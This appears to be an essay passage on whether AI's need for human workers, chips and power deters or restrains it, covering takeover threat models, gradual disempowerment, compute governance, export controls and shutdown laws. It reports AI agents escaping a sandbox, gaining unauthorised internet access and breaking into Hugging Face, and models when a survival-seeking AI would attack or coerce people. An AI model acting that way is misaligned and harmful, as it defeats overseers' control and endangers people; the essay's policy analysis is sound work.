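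This is a good point about an AI that practises in secret, but it may not apply to one that learns the work on a company's orders, as an AI in SK hynix's planned autonomous fab would. AI Impacts says that asking an AI to prove it could reproduce itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes, would be obviously dangerous, but asking one to keep a fab running overnight doesn't sound dangerous.

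Readers discussed the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the title *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely be competent enough to have secured its independence first, or at least to foresee the problem. Another worried about a much weaker system, and compared the result to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this scenario, an AI plays the part of a villain without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computers, communications and power to cause a disaster. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is there to help and the phones don't work. The AI eventually fails because it depends on people, but only after it has harmed them.

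Dependence on people would deter a system that cares only about its own survival if the system believed it was more likely to survive by cooperating than by attacking. Suppose it thinks it would have a 5% chance of surviving if it attacked, because it can't run the power grid, and a 60% chance if it cooperated, because people might replace it with a newer model. It would then cooperate. If people announced that they would delete it tomorrow, and its chance of surviving through cooperation fell to 1%, it would attack even though the attack would still be very likely to fail. It would also attack in the first case if it wrongly believed that its chance of surviving alone was 80%.

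A reply in another online discussion of this argument adds that the AI could attack before it had a working fab, as long as it was confident of building one before its chips wore out. It might also fear that people would create a rival AI, which could be a bigger threat to it than the people themselves.

The risk of a misjudgement grows with the number of systems. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of making such a mistake, the probability that at least one made it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and a system with such poor judgement would often be too incompetent to do much harm. Still, the deterrent has to work on every dangerous system, including the one that misjudges itself most.

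### Extinction and loss of control

Cotra distinguishes between killing everyone and taking control. AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would not survive either. But she thinks they might take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did important physical work. They could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed.

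A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, considers only extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule out that it could do so with disease. They also concluded that extremely powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable.

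They also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

The last condition exists because killing most people wouldn't cause extinction. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, while a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would still have to find the survivors, and by then its own support would be gone. If it had depended on 30 million workers and they died at the same rate as everyone else, about 3,000 would be left, scattered around the world. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the infrastructure AI now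 relies on would "almost certainly shut down" in such a scenario.

This is the best support for the argument from dependence, though it may not cover every case. The Sociable lists three minimum requirements for the greenhouse gas scenario, and surviving without people isn't one of them. The gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the harm might continue after the AI that caused it had stopped. Dependence on people would still deter an AI that wanted to survive, but not one that didn't care about surviving.

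The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about threats to humanity, objects that RAND used the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

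The ratio is a misleading measure of what conquest takes, because the German army had already overrun much of the country and could have bombed other cities. But the occupation that followed supports this argument even better than the surrender does. The Germans depended on Dutch officials, farmers and railway workers for years. This gave the workers some power, but less than the occupiers had over them, and it didn't make the Dutch free. When the railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed. They also blocked food shipments to the west of the country for weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people.

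Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could threaten people even without bodies. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In his view, they could earn money and pay people, win allies through promises or threats, and deceive others about what they were working on. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would worry about them, even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

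Karnofsky expects the AI systems to be numerous, so he doesn't assume that they are cleverer than people. Suppose training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people. With the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Binder uses, there would be about 30 million copies, still far more than the staff of any company.

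These figures show that AI systems without bodies could have a lot of influence, but not that they would work together against people, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. Hiring people also leaves traces, and allies can change their minds. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't require the AI systems to run a mine or a power station on their own, because people could keep doing that work throughout, much as they did in the occupied Netherlands.

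Loss of control may also be harder to see coming than self-sufficiency. Machines that could replace the whole AI stack would need millions of robots and many unstaffed factories, which people could count. By contrast, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025) finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency, since a system attempting a takeover would probably try to depend less on people. Watching for those steps would miss a system that attempted a takeover while continuing to depend on people.

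### The case for lasting protection

The most optimistic view is that people will remain the cheapest way to get many physical jobs done, so even a selfish AI would prefer to leave society alone. If Lee is right that companies will keep hiring people for the last part of each job, this protection against extinction could well last half a century.

An AI that wanted only to survive would also have an easier option than conquest. It could earn money online, rent servers and rely on the economy to maintain them. Replacing every miner, lorry driver and mechanic so that it could kill them would be very expensive and might expose the plan. Human workers already exist, heal themselves and go where the pay is good. An AI that depended on them would have a reason to keep society stable, and perhaps to stop more reckless AI systems.

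Trade can also benefit both sides when one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can make 10 gearboxes or 100 circuit boards in a day, while a person can make one gearbox or two boards. For each gearbox it makes, the robot makes 10 fewer boards, while the person makes only two fewer. If the AI trades people five boards for each gearbox, both sides end up with more. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, and it holds however good the robots are, as long as there aren't enough of them to do everything.

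Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot costs $30,000, as Binder assumes, and works for 40,000 hours before it wears out, it costs 75 cents an hour plus power and repairs. Once robots that can do the same work are plentiful, few employers would pay a person much more than that. Trade also protects people only if the other side can't take what they own. Suppose a person does work worth $20,000 a year but lives on land and energy that machines could use to produce $30,000. A ruler who cared only about output would gain $10,000 a year by taking the land and energy.

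Some people who expect AI to keep needing humans don't find this very comforting. One reader of the AI Impacts essay thinks the cheapest and fastest way for a greedy AI to become self-sufficient would involve keeping "a number of humans around", possibly for generations. He adds that the AI might control them with implants.

### How ordinary automation could end the dependence

People could also lose this protection without any AI trying to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need them. People vote and choose what to buy, and they also do the work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If machines did the work, workers would lose most of that income, and companies would have less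 reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on keeping human workers and decision-makers would lose business to one that didn't, and investors would prefer the company that could expand by copying software. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take. That could make the change hard to reverse in the AI stack. If nobody trained in crystal growing for 20 years, for example, people might no longer be able to take the job back.

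Workers might feel most needed shortly before machines replaced them. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Binder likewise thinks a robot boom might at first draw more people into factories, because investors would be short of machines and builders. High wages for electricians and fab technicians would therefore be poor evidence that AI's dependence on people would last.

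How badly people would do is less certain. In the milder outcome, they might live well from shares, pensions or government payments but have little say in what the economy was for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't afford necessities. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

The same change could affect governments, which have always needed people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated police and soldiers would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

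Binder compares workers to horses, which pulled ploughs and carried cavalry until engines made them surplus. He says rulers who get their money from oil can already ignore their people, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". It would also change the balance of power between countries. A small country with automated factories could make more weapons than a much more populous one, and if output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much.

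The oil comparison has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. That is encouraging, since many countries would already have elections and courts before widespread automation. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if a government no longer needed its people. And people, unlike horses, own property and can vote for laws that protect them while they still have influence.

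*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" as a form of robot tax, concludes that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to. But Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with relying on redistribution. If most citizens lived on state payments, the state would have much more economic power over them than they had over it. The payments would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needed the recipients.

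*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology advances uninterrupted while people lose power. But the AI stack would still need people for much of that time, so automation might stall if poverty or unrest kept technicians away from the fabs. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that past systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they relied on the people they were failing. A similar collapse could stop disempowerment partway, but only if it came before machines could do the essential work, and people would suffer greatly in regaining their influence this way.

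## Control of chips and power as a brake on AI

People own the chips and the power stations, so they could use AI's need for hardware to restrain it. A government might stop companies from training a model it considered too dangerous, or cut the power to one that was already causing harm. *Compute governance* means using rules and controls on computing hardware to influence how people develop and use AI. Unlike deterrence, it can work on an AI system that doesn't care about its own survival, but only if somebody is able and willing to switch the system off.

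### Why hardware is easier to control than software

The standard account comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and trained models that AI also depends on, because it has four properties:

- *Detectable*: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power and cooling.
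- *Excludable*: whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with an algorithm once it is public.
- *Quantifiable*: inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they are.
- *Concentrated supply*: only a few companies can do certain essential steps in making the chips.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that satellite photographs could miss data centres that are underground or inside other industrial buildings, and can't show which model a data centre is running.

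Since 2024 the largest sites have become even easier to find. Sastry and colleagues described a supercomputer with 20,000 accelerators that used a little over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that six buildings at one campus in Abilene, Texas, have a capacity of about 618 megawatts. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a few fabs still make virtually all high-end chips, and relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

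But Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers also have more ways to improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions distillation and *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a finished model can give better answers if it computes for longer on each question. A rule that applies only to very large training runs therefore misses a growing number of dangerous systems each year.

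### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the policy keeps changing. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful accelerator, to approved Chinese customers. A rule in January 2026 limited these shipments to half the number shipped to American customers. China then restricted imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were left in Hong Kong without permission to enter. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping such chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

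Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad that they can't buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia.

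On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit remote access to US AI chips abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and about 20 other countries access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 accelerators.

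The Llama 3 training run illustrates the limit's effect. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, and 750 of them would take more than three years to do what Meta's did in 54 days. But if the compute needed for the same result fell threefold in a year, the job would take 13 months. If it fell sixtyfold, the top of Barnett's range, the job would take 20 days. The Commerce Department would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain its effect.

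Evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese companies by making compute scarcer and more expensive, but don't keep it out entirely. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes the president of the Chinese company Tencent as saying that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". It also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. These suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China.

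Export controls mainly affect which country has the chips, because if Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, it will probably sell it to a data centre somewhere else. The controls aren't meant to slow AI everywhere.

### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they completed an audit. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Many of these projects will probably never be built. Abbott's reasons were the cost and reliability of electricity, water supplies and the effect on local communities, rather than any danger from AI. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, according to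 Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The pause had large gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that the August order might not cover sites that generate all their own power, or those in about 50 counties outside the main grid. The pause also did not affect data centres that were already connected. Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two buildings in Abilene came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause.

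Regulators resumed work on permits in mid-November, although the grid operator wasn't due to report its full findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The pause could soon return, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she has promised an immediate moratorium. New York also began a year-long halt in July, and the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications.

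Stopping new grid connections slows the growth of compute but leaves every working accelerator running. A 2025 Texas law is closer to an off switch, since it requires large new customers to accept that the grid operator may cut off their power in an emergency. Legislators wrote it to deal with power shortages, but it shows that a state can make accepting such cutoffs a condition of connection.

### Laboratories that stopped training

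OpenAI has twice paused training because of its models' behavior. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

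The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October. These pauses show that a laboratory can stop quickly and learn something while it waits. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue, and a company in a close race might decide differently. Stopping work on a new model is also much easier than switching off one that customers already rely on.

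### Someone has to notice

Sastry and colleagues write that the owner of a computer can easily expel hackers "once their intrusion is detected". An incident in July 2026 shows how important that condition is. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI controlled the hardware and could have stopped the agents at any point, but that control was no use until someone there knew what the agents were doing. The company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

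Laws that let officials order AI systems shut down have the same problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of $20 million a day. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. The bill might not have covered that attack, because the attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

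A Californian proposal would be faster. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a serious incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The state could then order a shutdown that would stay in force while the company appealed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a more cautious bill, supported by Anthropic, under which the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge before it could block the release of a model, and no other federal body could block one.

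Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off, or what would justify it. Those questions would be hard to settle during a three-day attack.

### What would weaken the brake

The first threat is that capable models need much less hardware to run than to train. Barnett says that training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The best publicly released models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary disk. If a dangerous model got out, governments would have to watch a huge number of small clusters and couldn't verify that every copy had been deleted. The Californian report concedes that models already on independent servers would be hard to disable.

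An AI system might also copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models' success rate on its simplified self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Training could become harder to find if developers spread it over many sites. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes a method for networks of small participants to train capable models on consumer hardware, and presents this as a way around the concentration of compute. If a developer divided 100,000 accelerators among sites of 500 each, inspectors would have to find 200 sites instead of one. Barnett suggests that governments could lower the cluster size that triggers monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for the unusual traffic between sites. Either measure would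 extend monitoring to many more people who have no connection to dangerous AI.

A grid operator can't cut power to data centres that generate their own. Pauses like the one in Texas may encourage companies to build them. International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining way round the order, and Kern mentions a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid. A government could still close the gas pipeline or send police to the site, but that would take longer than opening a switch in a control room, and a solar-powered site would have no pipeline.

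### What a week's shutdown would cost

A government that can switch off AI might still not dare to. The table shows what switching off all AI for a week would cost a country at two levels of reliance. The country produces $30 trillion a year, roughly as much as the United States, or $577 billion a week. The percentages are invented.

| | Low reliance | High reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output that AI produces | 2% | 40% |
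| Share of AI's work that people could take over for the week | 50% | 10% |
| Other output lost for each dollar of AI output lost | none | 50 cents |
| Total output lost | 1% | 54% |
| Cost of the week | $5.8 billion | $312 billion |

AI produces 20 times as much in the second case, but the shutdown costs 54 times as much, partly because fewer people still know how to do the work and partly because other businesses have come to depend on it. Neither figure includes deaths, which could be the greater loss if hospitals and waterworks relied on AI.

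Officials might suspect that an AI system is about to cause $10 trillion of damage, and that a week's shutdown would prevent it. If they care only about the expected cost, they should order the shutdown at low reliance if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,700, but at high reliance only if it is above 1 in 32. They would therefore need much stronger evidence at high reliance, and the system would have more time to cause damage while they collected it.

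A partial shutdown would be cheaper. If the country switched off only its newest models, and older ones could do 90% of the work, the cost at high reliance would fall to about $31 billion. Similarly, Barnett's proposed international agreement would ban large new training runs but let people keep using existing models that aren't dangerous. This approach works only if officials know which models are safe and can switch the others off separately.

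### Strong for years, or weakest when needed?

The optimistic case is that nobody can hide or quickly replace the industry that makes AI chips. Barnett accepts much of this, although he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. He notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so governments should be able to track new ones for some time. The United States and China also dominate AI, so an agreement between them could cover most of it. They would have to accept inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted nuclear weapons inspections despite deep distrust.

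Controlling the supply of new chips would work slowly. If nobody could buy replacements and 9% of accelerators failed each year, about 62% would still be working after five years. If the compute needed for a given result also fell threefold each year, the remaining chips could do about 150 times as much as the full stock could at the start. A ban on new chips would therefore need to come with limits on AI research. Barnett expects these limits to be harder to verify, and they would be even less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

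On the pessimistic view, the brake gets weaker as AI gets more dangerous. A system that could do great harm would probably also be very useful, so companies would want to run it everywhere and the public might oppose switching it off. Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and the development of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks there may be no clear warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

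He therefore wants governments to prepare now. They could register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent compute from large data centres instead of buying chips. He says this would cost relatively little today. Sastry and colleagues are more worried about side effects, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power in whoever controls the chips. A government able to switch off any AI system could disable its opponents' systems.

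The pessimists are probably right that controlling chips and power wouldn't stop a dangerous model that has already spread, since it could run outside the large, visible data centres. The optimists have a better case about training the next model, which still requires a site that inspectors could find. Governments would therefore have the most control before a model is trained, when they have the least evidence that it would be dangerous. Incidents in testing can provide some of that evidence early, as they did at OpenAI, but this helps only if the company reports them and someone outside it has the authority to act.
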